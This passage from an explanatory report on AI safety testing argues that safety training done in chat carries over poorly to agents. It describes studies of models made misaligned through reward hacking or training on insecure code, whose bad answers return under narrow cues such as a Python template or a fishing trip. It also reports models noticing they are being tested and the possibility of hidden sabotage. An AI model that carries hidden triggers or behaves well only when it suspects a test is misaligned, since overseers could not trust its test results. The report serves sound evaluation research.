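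Gupta and colleagues also looked inside their models for a signal that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool at all. Refusal in these models therefore seems to carry over only partly from chat to tool use.

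These experiments, like the capability comparisons between harnesses, use the same weights throughout, so they don't show whether training caused the gap between chat and action. Some of that gap is easy to close without training. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but cut Mistral's only from 25% to 23%.

### When training improves only one setting

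Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young apply the same argument to training. Standard safety training rewards the better of two short text answers, so the good behaviour it teaches may not extend to agents. Training the model as an agent in one harness might not be enough either, because customers can put it in harnesses its developer has never seen. Skills have the same problem to some extent, since the agents tested in an unfamiliar harness kept only part of their gains.

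For alignment, some of the best evidence is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues describe. The models had become broadly misaligned through reward hacking. Safety training on chat-style prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests with agentic tasks. This before-and-after comparison shows that the training reduced misalignment much more on the chat-style tests than on those agentic tests. The 70% figure is the worst case, so the training may have worked better on other agentic tests.

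Dubiński and colleagues found a similar dependence on a cue as small as a formatting instruction. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The trained model gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of a standard set of questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template. The original model gave no misaligned answers with that prompt, so the behaviour came from the training.

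Another copy was trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would be unlikely to think of asking about fishing.

A more encouraging result comes from training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Misaligned answers became very rare on the standard questions, and the rate was only about 0.4% even with the Python template. Chat training carried over much better here than in MacDiarmid and colleagues' agentic tests. One likely reason is that the template still involves a single question and answer, which is much closer to chat than a long task with tools is.

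Inoculation prompting creates the same problem for testers, since a model can appear aligned without its training prompt but misbehave with a similar one. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, even prompts about unusual tips raised the misalignment rate. A developer should therefore test the model with the training prompt, close variants and prompts that mean the opposite. Outside testers can do this only if the developer shares the training prompts.

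### Telling a training effect from a difficult setting

As with capability scores, finding out what training contributed requires results from the model before training and from a control copy. Here, the control had the same amount of safety training in the agent harness. These invented figures show the share of tasks on which each model does something harmful, using the same grader throughout.

| Model | Chat | Agent harness |
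|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40% | 50% |
| After safety training in chat | 2% | 35% |
| After safety training in the harness | 6% | 5% |

After chat training, the model does harm 33 percentage points more often in the harness than in chat. Ten points of that gap existed before training, and the other 23 arose because training removed 38 points of harm in chat but only 15 in the harness. The last row shows that the same amount of training could have removed nearly all of the harm in the harness. If the copy in that row had also scored 35% there, the more likely explanation would be that harmful behaviour is harder to train away in agents, wherever the training takes place.

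This comparison covers only one harness. To find out whether the copy trained in it has learned to behave well more generally, the developer would have to test that copy in another harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several harnesses to judge a model's capabilities. The case for using several is stronger for alignment, where bad behavior in a single setting can matter more than the average.

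### What testers disclose

According to Gringras, leading developers already use harnesses when they test for dangerous capabilities. They still call the model directly for the bias, sycophancy and truthfulness benchmarks in their model cards (the documents they publish with new models). Those scores measure how the model behaves as a chatbot, and are weak evidence of how it behaves as an agent.

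*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of one alignment test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The researchers started from Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the user and invents the tool outputs. The results often looked fake, so they built a harness that copies Claude Code's tools and context management.

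The new harness produced more realistic transcripts, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged less test-like than plain Petri's 74% of the time. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell the harness's transcripts from real Claude Code sessions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognize as tests. Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, its good result may not carry over to real use.

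Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The wording of the test affected the results. Because the model running the test was instructed to look for misalignment, it sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about training a model to do students' homework, which the tested models sometimes refused. The test could also rewind a conversation after a refusal and try again, so the refusal rates depend on whether one counts the last attempt, any attempt or the average.

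Souly and colleagues disclose these details, so an outside reader can judge the result. The result still covers only one kind of work in a harness modelled on one product, and they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose checking a test by running it on models deliberately trained to misbehave, in several harnesses and situations, to see how often it detects the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues' models would be hard cases, because they pass the standard questions and their makers know which prompts bring the misbehaviour back. If a test failed to detect misbehaviour in these models, a new model's pass on that test would give little reason for confidence.
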